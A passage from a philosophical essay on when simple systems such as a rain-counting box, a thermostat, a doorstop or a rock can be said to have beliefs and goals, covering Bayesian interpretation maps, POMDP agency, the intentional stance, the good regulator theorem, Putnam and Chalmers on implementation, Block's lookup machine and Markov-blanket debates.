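| 1 | 2/3 | 56% | 3/4 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 4/5 | 60% | 9/10 | 70% |
| 3 | 8/9 | 63% | 27/28 | 73% |
| 4 | 16/17 | 65% | 81/82 | 74% |

Any pair of rates that add up to 1 would also work, and so would any starting odds, since a count of 0 could stand for odds that already favour a wet climate. The hypotheses don't have to be about weather either. With the same numbers, a count of 3 in the turnstile box could mean "8/9 sure that this is the busy season", and the equation would still hold.

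A box that stores more can be read in even more varied ways. Another machine in the same paper keeps separate tallies of its two kinds of input, each starting at 1. After four wet days and one dry day, it holds 5 and 2. On one standard reading, the box is estimating how often it rains, and it started with every rate from 0 to 100% possible. Its estimate is now 5/7, or 71%. An interpreter can also subtract one tally from the other and apply the first counter's map to the difference of 3, which makes the box 8/9 sure of a wet climate. After ten wet days and seven dry ones, the first reading gives an estimate of only 11/19, or 58%, while the second still gives 8/9. Both readings are consistent with everything the box does.

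Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's workings cannot show which interpretation is correct. They suggest that something else might, such as the designer's intention or what natural selection favoured. This would work for a rain counter with a manual, but it might not decide between 8/9 and 27/28, since an engineer may build a counter without having any rates in mind.

A consistent interpretation also doesn't have to be true of the world. The condition depends on the machine's states, its inputs and the interpreter's model, but not on where the inputs come from. If wet and dry days alternate, the counter alternates between 0 and 1, and on the first reading its confidence in a wet climate alternates between 1/2 and 2/3 forever. A person would soon notice the pattern, but the counter can't, because it is interpreted as assuming that each day's weather is independent of the last. Given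 that assumption, its reasoning is perfect. This seems right as an account of belief, because people can reason well from a mistaken picture of the world.

### Where the equation asks too much or too little

Every machine has some consistent interpretation. An observer can always say that a system is certain of one thing and stays certain, since no evidence changes a probability of 1. This interpretation is trivial because it assigns the same belief to every state. The interesting machines also have non-trivial interpretations.

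Nontrivial interpretations are easy to lose. The equation depends on which changes of state are possible, not on how probable they are. Suppose a fault could send the register from any number to any other, whatever the day's weather, with a probability of one in a billion. Given today's count and an input the box is supposed to consider possible, Bayes' rule gives a single belief that the box should have afterwards. Since any state might come next, every state has to carry that same belief, and only trivial interpretations are left. Real registers presumably have such faults, so on a strict reading real rain counters are reasoners only in a trivial sense, and brains would do even worse. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, and the theory needs one before it can apply to living tissue or ordinary electronics.

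In another respect, the equation is too lenient. If a machine receives an input to which it supposedly assigned zero probability, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the rule is undefined and the condition permits any new belief. Suppose the rain sensor can also send "no reading", which would leave the count unchanged, but it never does. An interpreter can say that the box is certain every day that the next input will be "no reading". Every input it actually receives then had zero probability under its supposed beliefs, so she can assign whatever beliefs she likes to the counts, such as 99% confidence in a wet climate at odd numbers and 1% at even ones. Virgo and colleagues recognise that such inputs put no constraint on beliefs, and one change they consider, requiring that no input count as impossible, would rule out this interpretation.

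### No effects required

The definition of a machine doesn't include outputs, so the sealed counter, which affects nothing on the roof, is as good a reasoner as one with a display. A Weather Watcher would also be a reasoner if its inner states changed in the right way as the clouds came and went. On this account, a belief doesn't have to affect the believer's environment.

More surprisingly, the copy register also passes, although it has no effects inside the box either. We can treat the copy as a separate machine. Its input each evening is the number in the count, which becomes its next state whatever it held before. The interpreter's model now includes a hidden running total as well as a hidden climate, and the total goes up by 1 after a wet day and down by 1 after a dry one. When the copy holds 3, she reads it as certain that the total is 3 and 8/9 sure that the climate is wet. If the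 next input is 4, Bayes' rule raises the 8/9 to 16/17. The copy now holds 4, which she reads as 16/17 sure, so the map is consistent. If someone sets the copy to 40 by hand, the 4 that arrives in the evening has probability zero under her interpretation, so the condition allows any next state.

In this case the earlier belief did not help produce the later one. The equation tests only whether each belief is the right successor to the one before. Anyone who thinks reasoning is a causal process therefore needs to add a causal condition, such as Salmon's mark test, which the count passes and the copy fails.

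### Adding goals and actions

A reasoner has beliefs but no goals, and it doesn't act on its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask what else a system needs to count as an agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way of describing a decision problem for someone who can't see the true state of the world. It specifies the possible hidden states, the available actions, the probabilities of the next hidden state and observation after each action, and a reward that depends on the state and the action. Solving the problem means finding the optimal policy, $\pi^*$, which picks an action for every possible belief to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

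Biehl and Virgo consider machines whose output $\omega(y)$ depends on their state $y$. An interpreter can treat such a machine as an agent if she can find a POMDP and an interpretation map that meet two conditions. First, the beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires, allowing for whatever effects the machine's actions would have according to the model. Second, the output must always be the best action given the belief:

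$$\omega(y) = \pi^*(\psi(y)).$$

The rewards, like the hypotheses, are part of the interpretation. The machine never observes them, and nothing in the world has to correspond to them. To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a problem with two hidden states, two actions and two possible observations, which Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. Under the map, this number represents the probability of the first hidden state, and the machine changes its action when it reaches about 0.12.

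The umbrella counter, which opens its umbrella at a count of 3 or more, is a simpler example. Suppose a day's rain on an uncovered roof does £100 of damage and opening the umbrella for a day costs £61. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the best policy is to open it whenever the expected damage is greater than the cost. On the reading with rates of 2/3 and 1/3, the expected damage is £60 at a count of 2 and about £63 at a count of 3. The box should therefore open the umbrella at 3 but not at 2, which is what it does.

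Watching the umbrella doesn't show that this reading is better than the one with rates of 3/4 and 1/4, because the interpreter can change the goal along with the belief. On the second reading, the expected damage is £70 at a count of 2 and about £73 at a count of 3. If opening the umbrella costs £72, the box again does exactly what it should. So the same behaviour fits both a fairly confident box with an umbrella that is cheap to open and a very confident box with one that is expensive to open.

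If the costs are settled independently, however, the behaviour does distinguish between the sets of beliefs. At a cost of £61, a box with the second set should open its umbrella at a count of 1, where the expected damage is £62.50. The actual box waits until 3, so the second set doesn't fit. Ramsey used ethically neutral propositions to solve the same problem for people, but the counter can't rank holidays and days at work, so an interpreter would have to get the counter's goals from another source, such as the engineer's budget.

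The standard of optimality is so strict that a box that opened its umbrella one day late each year would not count as solving this problem, and few people would either. Biehl and Virgo say they chose exact optimality because it allows a precise definition, not because it is realistic. They also don't claim that every agent must be rational or have beliefs and goals.

The actions in an interpretation need not reach the outside world. A machine with no outputs can still have a consistent interpretation in which its internal state influences the hidden state of the world, but these "actions" exist only in the interpretation. A sealed box could in principle count as believing that it controls the weather, as long as its states changed in the way that belief required.

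Suppose a system's only possible action is to sit there. That action is the best one available whatever reward an interpreter assumes, so the second condition is always satisfied. She may say that the sealed counter longs for a wet climate or dreads one. But the first condition still applies, so she may not say both that wet days are evidence for a wet climate and that a step from 3 to 4 makes the counter less sure of one. For a Weather Watcher, this method would restrict which beliefs an interpreter could attribute to it, but not which desires. Strawson would look for its desires in its feelings, which this mathematics does not represent.

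### Looking only at behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance starts from what a system does, not from its internal states. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical treatment in the same spirit. They assume the interpreter knows the system's policy, a full account of how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. She doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

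The interpreter then imagines a world for the system to act in, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. At each step, this world receives the system's action and returns an input. It may also register a success, which the system cannot observe. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a better chance of achieving at least one success. If the system's policy is optimal, the interpreter may say that the system believes it is in that world and is trying to succeed there. The teleo-environment represents beliefs and goals together, and the two are hard to separate.

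This method has a striking result for systems that can't act. Write $V(\pi, \varepsilon)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves at least one success in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$. The interpreter may attribute $\varepsilon$ to a system with policy $\pi$ if

$$V(\pi, \varepsilon) \geq V(\pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every possible policy } \pi'.$$

Now suppose that the system has only one possible action. Its only policy is then to perform that action at every step, whatever the inputs are. The inequality becomes $V(\pi, \varepsilon) \geq V(\pi, \varepsilon)$, which is true for every $\varepsilon$. The system is therefore optimal for every goal in every environment, and the interpreter may attribute any beliefs and goals to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) allows this case, because it requires only that the set of actions is finite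 and not empty.

A Weather Watcher is such a system if we count its stillness as its one action. Under this method, we can equally well say that it believes rain is coming and wants to stay dry, or that it believes it is at the bottom of the sea and wants to be left alone. A Weather Watcher that dreads rain and one that hopes for rain have the same policy, so the method allows the same interpretations of both. This is a more exact form of the problem with Dennett's lectern. The method rules out an interpretation only when the system could have acted differently. The umbrella counter has two actions, so some interpretations of it can be ruled out. For example, its policy would not be optimal if success meant that rain fell on an uncovered roof on the first wet day after the count reached 3.

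Being able to act doesn't make the attribution unique, however. McGregor and colleagues report that for any deterministic policy there is a teleo-environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. The interpreter imagines a world where any departure from what the system does would make success impossible. For example, a man who paces up and down all day would be optimal in a world that rewards exactly that amount of pacing. Because a deterministic system's behaviour always fits some goal, an observer can't show that the system is not an agent by looking for behaviour that fits no goal.

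Beliefs attributed in this way can also change oddly over time. McGregor and colleagues describe a task whose first step succeeds nine times out of ten. After a success, only action A would succeed again; after a failure, only action B would succeed. The system can't tell which situation it is in, but it needs only one success, so it should choose B, the action that works if the first step failed. A bystander who had seen the same inputs and actions would say there is a 10% chance that the system is in the second situation. But the rule that keeps the attributed beliefs consistent with optimal behaviour updates them as if success has not yet occurred, which makes the system certain that it is in the second situation.

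McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering. They show that an interpreter can avoid it by starting with a slightly different world, in which success can happen only once. Ordinary Bayesian updating then gives an acceptable attribution at each step. Behaviour alone doesn't determine which of the two descriptions to use, so it doesn't determine whether the system is 10% sure or certain.

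The attributed beliefs are also coarser than human ones. A woman who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the square of that number is 49. The two claims describe the same state of the world, so a teleo-environment can't represent the difference. McGregor and colleagues think a theory would need to distinguish the two beliefs to explain delays and errors in a system's behaviour.

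### Every good regulator has a model

These methods all begin by choosing a model and checking whether a system fits it. Other researchers, starting in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, have tried to show that any system good enough at its task must have a model. In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it, but their proof covered only good regulators that are not needlessly complicated. Researchers in artificial life have since built many systems that do their jobs with no apparent model.

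In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result by changing what it means to have a model. They treat a belief as a set of possibilities rather than a probability. For example, believing that a room is at 19 or 20 degrees means ruling out every other temperature without saying which of the two is more likely.

Imagine a thermostat with two states, on and off, in a room whose temperature is always a whole number of degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. After each change, a sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20, and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches on at "cold" and off at "warm", and it stays as it was at "fine". An observer decides that its job is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. If it starts on in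 a room at 19 degrees, the thermostat and room together go through

$$(\text{on}, 19) \to (\text{on}, 20) \to (\text{off}, 21) \to (\text{off}, 20) \to (\text{on}, 19)$$

and so on for ever.

These four combinations form what Virgo and colleagues call a regulating set, $R$. A regulating set contains at least one combination, every combination in it meets the observer's standard, and once the thermostat and room are in the set they never leave it. The thermostat is a good regulator because such a set exists. To find out what it believes in a given state, the observer lists the temperatures that occur with that state in $R$:

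$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}.$$

When the thermostat is on, it believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21.

By the theorem, a system is a good regulator with regulating set $R$ if and only if the beliefs defined in this way meet three requirements. They must change consistently with a correct model of the environment, at least one state must have a belief that leaves some possibility open, and in every state the system must believe that its goal is currently met. Almost all of the proof concerns the first requirement. Suppose that the thermostat is in state $x$ and considers temperature $y$ possible. Then $(x, y)$ is in $R$. A minute later, the thermostat and room are in some new combination $(x', y')$, which must also be in $R$ because nothing leaves $R$. By the definition of belief, the thermostat in its new state considers $y'$ possible. Its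 new belief therefore includes everything that could have followed from its old one, given its action and the sensor reading, as consistency requires. Each step also works in reverse, so consistent beliefs imply that nothing leaves $R$. The other two requirements restate that $R$ is not empty and that everything in it meets the observer's standard.

This kind of consistency is weaker than the Bayesian kind because a system may forget. Suppose the thermostat is on and believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After a minute of heating, the room should be at 20 or 21, and a report of "fine" rules out 21. But the thermostat stays on, so its belief goes back to "19 or 20". It has lost information that a careful person would have kept, which the theorem allows as long as the thermostat never rules out the actual temperature.

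The thermostat's beliefs still depend on the observer's choices. If she would accept any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees, she can keep the same four combinations or add a fifth, $(\text{on}, 18)$, which leads to $(\text{on}, 19)$. With the larger set, a thermostat that is on believes that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, although neither its wiring nor the room has changed. The theorem also doesn't require a belief to do much. A regulator with only one state, such as a doorstop, has a belief that never changes.

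A system doesn't have to act on its surroundings for the theorem to apply. The observer's standard can concern the system's own state, such as an animal's body temperature, and the theorem requires no minimum number of actions. A Weather Watcher that stays alive in a mild valley could therefore be a good regulator of itself. Its beliefs about the valley would then depend on which of its inner states correspond to which kinds of weather. The behavioural method left those states out, so every attribution was allowed. The theorem's method includes them, but its results still depend on the standard and regulating set the observer picks.

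The theorem is an equivalence, so it doesn't show that good regulators succeed *because* they have beliefs. The thermostat's beliefs are defined by the combinations that occur while it is working properly. Saying that it believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when it is on means that the room is at one of those temperatures whenever it is on and working. This is a second description of the thermostat's success, so it can't also explain that success.

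## When every object can be given beliefs

The intentional stance works, to some extent, even on unlikely things. Dennett points out that we can predict a clam's behavior by saying that it won't open its shell until it is convinced that the danger has passed. Similarly, we could advise gardeners in places with late spring storms to choose apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious.

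Few people think that lightning believes anything. Requiring beliefs to have effects would not exclude it, since lightning has plenty of effects. Without that requirement, it is even harder to see what would stop us from giving beliefs to everything. Dennett thinks we would never finish sorting real believers from things we merely find it useful to treat as believers. But we can ask what is missing in some of the least convincing cases.

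### A doorstop and a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues describe a doorstop with one internal state, one action and one possible sensor reading. By their theorem about good regulators, an observer can still say that it has a belief, which is a set of situations in which the door is open and will stay open. That set can be very complicated. It might include every pattern of draughts too weak to move the doorstop and exclude every situation in which a child is about to kick it. The doorstop then in effect always believes that nobody is about to kick it, even when somebody is.

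The doorstop would be in the same state whatever was going on in the hall, so we can't learn anything about the hall by looking at it. All the detail in its "belief" comes from the observer's knowledge of the hall. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Her state changes with what she finds, so describing her beliefs gives us information about her as well as about the case.

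A thermostat is a better candidate for having beliefs, because it is in one state when the room is cold and another when the room is warm. Some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say that they only behave like agents. McGregor and colleagues think a theory should explain why they resemble agents, whichever side is right. Dennett first grants the thermostat a handful of beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then takes most of them back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that some A is too F or too G. We say that its belief is about a particular boiler only because it is wired to that boiler.

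The thermostat's belief lacks specific content, but Dennett thinks we could supply it by adding connections to the world. We could give the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that a building in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We could also let it choose its fuel and find the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device less suitable for any other job, since facts about Winnipeg wouldn't help it control a train's speed. Eventually we would be unable to imagine what else its states could be about, although Dennett says that more than one interpretation is always possible in principle.

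Some of these additions are ways of sensing and others are ways of acting. A Weather Watcher can have only the first kind, but these seem to determine much of what its states are about. If a creature sees clouds, feels the wind and remembers yesterday's storm, it is hard to interpret its states as being about a train.

### A rock in a drawer

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. A physical object implements an automaton if its own states correspond to the machine's and change in step with them. Some philosophers hold that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. Putnam concluded that they were wrong, since otherwise a rock would have a mind. Chalmers (1996) sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement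 Every Finite-State Automaton?*

He decides which physical states count as which automaton states after the physical states have occurred. For example, we can match an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, to a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If we call its states in the seven minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$, we can define A as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and B as being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

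We can use the same method to give a rock beliefs about the climate. Suppose a rock lies in a drawer in the house with the rain counter on its roof. The counter starts the week at 0. Wednesday is dry and the other weekdays are wet, so the count goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, which the observer reads as 67%, 80%, 67%, 80% and 89% sure that the climate is wet. Call the rock's physical states on those five evenings $r_1$ to $r_5$. She can stipulate that $r_1$ and $r_3$ mean 67%, $r_2$ and $r_4$ mean 80%, and $r_5$ means 89%. The rock's "beliefs" have then followed Bayes' rule all week.

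John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*.

Chalmers replies that a genuine correspondence has to hold for what would have happened under other conditions as well as for what did happen. Putnam's fails in two ways. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that isn't on Putnam's list. An automaton's rule also usually covers states and inputs that don't come up on a particular occasion, and nothing on the list corresponds to them. The wall fails for the same reasons. Even if its states matched WordStar's for a few minutes, they would almost certainly have stopped matching if someone had pressed a different key.

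The rock in the drawer shows the second fault. If Wednesday had been wet, the counter would have reached 3, which is interpreted as 89% confidence. The rock would presumably have gone into $r_3$ anyway, which is interpreted as 67%. So the rock's state doesn't depend on the weather. Chalmers says that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a thinker, because it could not have gone through any other. The consistency equation for interpretation maps already requires the kind of dependence the rock lacks, since it covers every change of state a machine can make. If $r_2$ leads to $r_3$ after both a wet day and a dry one, no single belief assigned to $r_3$ can be the right response to both.

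Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the series of states it goes through on one run. If a thinker and a rock can share a trace, we have to explain why states that neither entered should make a difference. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in an inactive part of someone's brain changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the person is experiencing now.

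That is a real difficulty for theories of conscious experience, but it is less troubling for belief, because we already describe people's beliefs partly by what they would do and think, as with the American and the church in Nice.

### A clock, a dial and a roll of paper

Chalmers then shows that adding two parts to the rock would repair Putnam's argument. One is a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the changes of state reliable, and the dial's other settings can stand for the runs that never took place. Chalmers proves that any object with both parts implements every automaton that has no inputs, including all the facts about what would have happened in those other runs.

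He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, not that rocks with clocks can think. Each state of such an automaton has only one possible successor, so the automaton has nothing to respond to.

Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, but a system can still imitate them if it has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. Suppose the box on the roof has no register and instead prints W or D on a roll of paper each evening. If the Ws outnumber the Ds by three, the observer can read the roll as "89% sure the climate is wet". This reading is correct for every week that could have happened, so the roll passes the test that the rock failed.

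Yet the roll seems to be only a record from which someone could form a belief. One difference between it and the count is that the roll takes the observer more work to read. The counter has already done the adding, so she only has to convert one number into a percentage. With the roll, she has to count all the letters herself, which takes longer every year.

A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes a similar complaint about the rock. It points out that a list of consecutive whole numbers could "implement" any computation in Putnam's way, with each number standing for one step, and that such a mapping only lists the steps. The post draws on the idea of a reduction, a translation of one problem into another. Computer scientists normally limit how much computation the translation may use, because otherwise it could solve the problem by itself. A limit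 of this kind might exclude the roll as well as the rock. Millhouse's limit on the length of the interpreting program would not exclude the roll, since "count the Ws and subtract the Ds" is a very short program, however long it takes to run.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Unlike the rock, Ned Block's imagined machine behaves perfectly. Its makers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one of the speakers is sensible throughout. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build it, because even with only ten possible remarks at each of a hundred turns, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But we can describe it, and it would have a good answer to anything the judge might have said.

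In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defines psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour, yet only one might be intelligent.

A smaller machine shows what is missing. Suppose an engineer replaces the register in the umbrella counter with a table that lists every possible sequence of wet and dry days in a thirty-day month, along with the right umbrella position after each. The table needs about two billion entries, while the register only has to hold a whole number from −30 to 30, which is 61 possible values. The umbrella opens and closes exactly as before. But the engineer could make the original box open its umbrella at a count of 2 instead of 3 by changing one setting. With the table, she has to find and change every entry for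 a sequence that gives a count of 2, and there are 210 of those for the tenth day alone.

The lookup machine therefore has no single state that affects many different answers. A woman who learns that the rain has stopped will answer questions about umbrellas, picnics and puddles differently because of that one fact. Block's machine would also give the right answers, but only because its makers wrote each one separately. If they had made a mistake about picnics, the machine's answers about puddles would have been the same.

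*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This objection requires a fault in how the machine talks. The machine does run out of things to say after an hour, but Block can keep postponing that by extending the table, so it seems better to look at how the machine produces its answers.

Chalmers's work on the rock led him to a similar problem. Suppose one automaton prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. By Chalmers's proof, the simple one would implement the complicated one if it also had an input memory and a dial. If minds depended only on automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mind, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

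To solve this, Chalmers describes a mind as a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose overall state is made up of many parts. Each part has its own region of the physical system, and what it does next depends on the others. The correspondence has to hold for every combination of the parts' states, including those that never occur. He found that an object could meet this requirement trivially by copying the whole previous state into every part at every step. But a system with three parts would then triple in size each time and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after a hundred steps, so no physically possible object could do this for long. Chalmers thinks that even an impossibly large object of this kind should fail, perhaps because it has no uniform mechanism behind each change, but he leaves the exact condition open.

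An object can implement more than one automaton at once, just as a computer can run two programs at once. Chalmers accepts that one lump of matter might therefore have two minds. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the idea that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. We have already had to accept that one system can be consistently interpreted as having different sets of beliefs, but it doesn't follow that all interpretations are equally good.

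### Testing an attribution

These cases suggest five conditions that an attributed belief might have to meet:

- *Variation*: the system has different beliefs in at least some of its different states.
- *Evidence*: the beliefs change in a sensible direction when relevant inputs arrive.
- *Error*: the system can be wrong.
- *Counterfactuals*: the interpretation also holds for inputs and states that did not occur.
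- *Brevity*: describing the system by its beliefs, including the key that links them to its states, takes less space than describing its mechanism.

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because any fixed claim about the world can be false. The belief attributed to the doorstop, that nobody is about to kick it, is false whenever somebody is. The rock's 89% would be misplaced if the climate were dry. It matters more that the *interpreter* can be wrong, which requires her to choose her key in advance. The observer who has read the rock's states up to Friday can't say what Saturday's will mean until she has seen Saturday's weather.

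The thermostat in the table below switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The rain counter has no umbrella or other output.

| Condition | Doorstop | Thermostat | Rain counter | Weather Watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | No. It has one state. | Yes, between two beliefs | Yes, with every count | Yes |
| Evidence | No | Yes, though it forgets | Yes, as Bayes' rule requires | Yes. It stops expecting rain when the clouds break up. |
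| Error | Yes, but nothing could correct it | Yes, if a candle warms the sensor | Yes, after a wet spell in a dry climate | Yes. It may expect rain on a dry evening. |
| Counterfactuals | Only trivially, as there is nothing else it could do | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its inner states |
| Brevity | No | No | Not for a single box | Probably, if the key is simple |

The thermostat and the counter meet every condition except brevity. The counter's rule, "Add 1 after a wet day and subtract 1 after a dry one", is shorter than any account that mentions a climate, two rates of rainfall and Bayes' rule, so the intentional reading of a single counter, though correct, is unnecessary. Dennett calls the intentional reading of a thermostat a "largely innocuous crutch" for people who don't understand the mechanism.

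Brevity can't be enough by itself, though, because the lookup table for the umbrella easily meets that standard. A few lines about how sure the box is would replace its two billion entries. Brevity shows that talk of beliefs is useful to an interpreter, but not that the system is organised like a believer.

The results for the Weather Watcher depend on its having many inner states that affect one another, as Strawson describes it. Chalmers discusses the similar case of a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. He says that this person still implements an automaton with inputs, because stimulating the optic nerve or the visual cortex would change the person's inner state. Even if we ignore inputs and outputs, the brain has separate parts, and there are facts about how each would change if another were different. Such facts also limit what we can say about a Weather Watcher, although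 its behaviour sets no limit.

None of the five conditions mentions effects, but the fourth implies that a state must have one kind of effect. Chalmers requires each change of state to happen however the system got into the earlier state. The count meets this requirement, but the copy register doesn't, because the count overwrites any number that someone sets in the copy by hand. So the copy doesn't implement the rain counter, unless we treat setting it by hand as too unusual a circumstance to matter. An interpreter can still treat the count as the copy's input, but then the copy implements only an automaton that repeats its input. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's condition for a system that revises its beliefs must therefore accept that each belief helps to produce the next one, but needn't accept that any belief affects what the system does to its surroundings.

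### The free energy principle

In neuroscience and biology, researchers disagree about whether it is informative to call a system's internal states beliefs. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, which holds that living things and other self-organising systems keep themselves going by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. If $x$ is some hidden fact about the world and $y$ is what the system observes, the free energy is

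$$F = D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid y)\big) - \ln p(y).$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probabilities that the system's internal states encode, and $p$ is a model of how hidden facts lead to observations. The first term measures how far $q$ is from the answer Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative and is zero when the two agree. The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so a system that lowers $F$ by changing its internal states is moving towards the Bayesian answer.

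The rain counter does this on the observer's usual reading. Suppose it has just had its first wet day. The model gave rain a probability of one half, so the second term adds about 0.69. If the count had stayed at 0, which means 50%, $F$ would be about 0.75. At a count of 1, which means 67%, the first term is zero and $F$ is about 0.69, the lowest value it can have.

Friston uses Markov blankets, which come from Pearl's work on probability, to identify which states are internal. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, make the rest irrelevant to predicting it. For example, once we know the count, last month's weather doesn't help us predict whether the umbrella is open. Friston and his colleagues treat a blanket of sensory and active states as the boundary between an organism and its environment, and they describe the states inside it as inferring what is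 outside.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) object that this confuses a model with the world it describes. Friston treats Markov blankets as boundaries in the world, but in Pearl's work they are features of a scientist's model, and his mathematics doesn't show that such boundaries exist.

Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make the neurons in a patient's spine fire, and so can a command from the patient's own brain. By Pearl's definition, a variable's Markov blanket includes the other causes of its effects, so the blanket around the brain's command includes the hammer and doesn't follow the edge of the patient's body. They ask whether the spinal neurons would then be inferring the doctor's intentions. A blanket's position also depends on which variables the scientist includes and how finely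 she divides them.

Bruineberg and colleagues also describe earlier work, by two of them and a third researcher, on a steam engine with a Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the engine's speed. The three showed that the engine and governor perform "active inference", the theory's term for acting and perceiving in ways that reduce free energy. They then asked what anyone could gain from describing the engine this way. As with the thermostat, the description may be correct, but we already understood the mechanism.

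Supporters of the principle have used it to address where the mind ends, what it takes to have a representation and what it is to be conscious, and have even applied it to the Earth's climate. If "belief" means only that someone can map a system's internal states onto probabilities that change correctly, then the rain counter has beliefs, and this tells us nothing about whether it is conscious. The larger conclusions need beliefs in a richer sense. Bruineberg and colleagues think those conclusions might still follow, but only with further philosophical premises that don't follow from the mathematics.

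They do not object to neuroscientists using the same tools to find out how an animal's brain models its surroundings. In one study they cite, researchers recorded people's brain activity and eye movements and compared several models of how vision guides where people look. Each model made predictions that the data could have contradicted, so the test gave a much better reason to attribute beliefs than the existence of a blanket does.

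Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but too sharp, because they see a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge Bruineberg and colleagues' view of blankets from a realist position. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, is more pessimistic than Bruineberg and colleagues. It argues that the programme in which one part of a mathematical model infers the state of another has no workable way forward, and that neither kind of blanket can settle philosophical disputes between internalists and externalists.

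A continuum is attractive because Dennett's patterns also fall somewhere between a mere tool and a hidden part, but each case needs its own argument for where it belongs. Having a blanket doesn't settle a system's place, since a governor and a human being can both have one. The conditions in the table, by contrast, at least separate a doorstop from a Weather Watcher.

Virgo and colleagues developed their good regulator theorem partly to understand the argument of one of Friston's papers without some of its technical assumptions. A map in that paper resembles their interpretation map, though they don't know whether the two are exactly related. Unlike the realists, they say openly that the beliefs depend on an observer's choices. They suggest that biology might make some of these choices less arbitrary. For instance, an observer could take a system's goal to be its own continued existence.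 That goal would suit a bacterium, which has to keep repairing itself to survive, but it would not exclude Putnam's rock, which continues to exist without doing anything.
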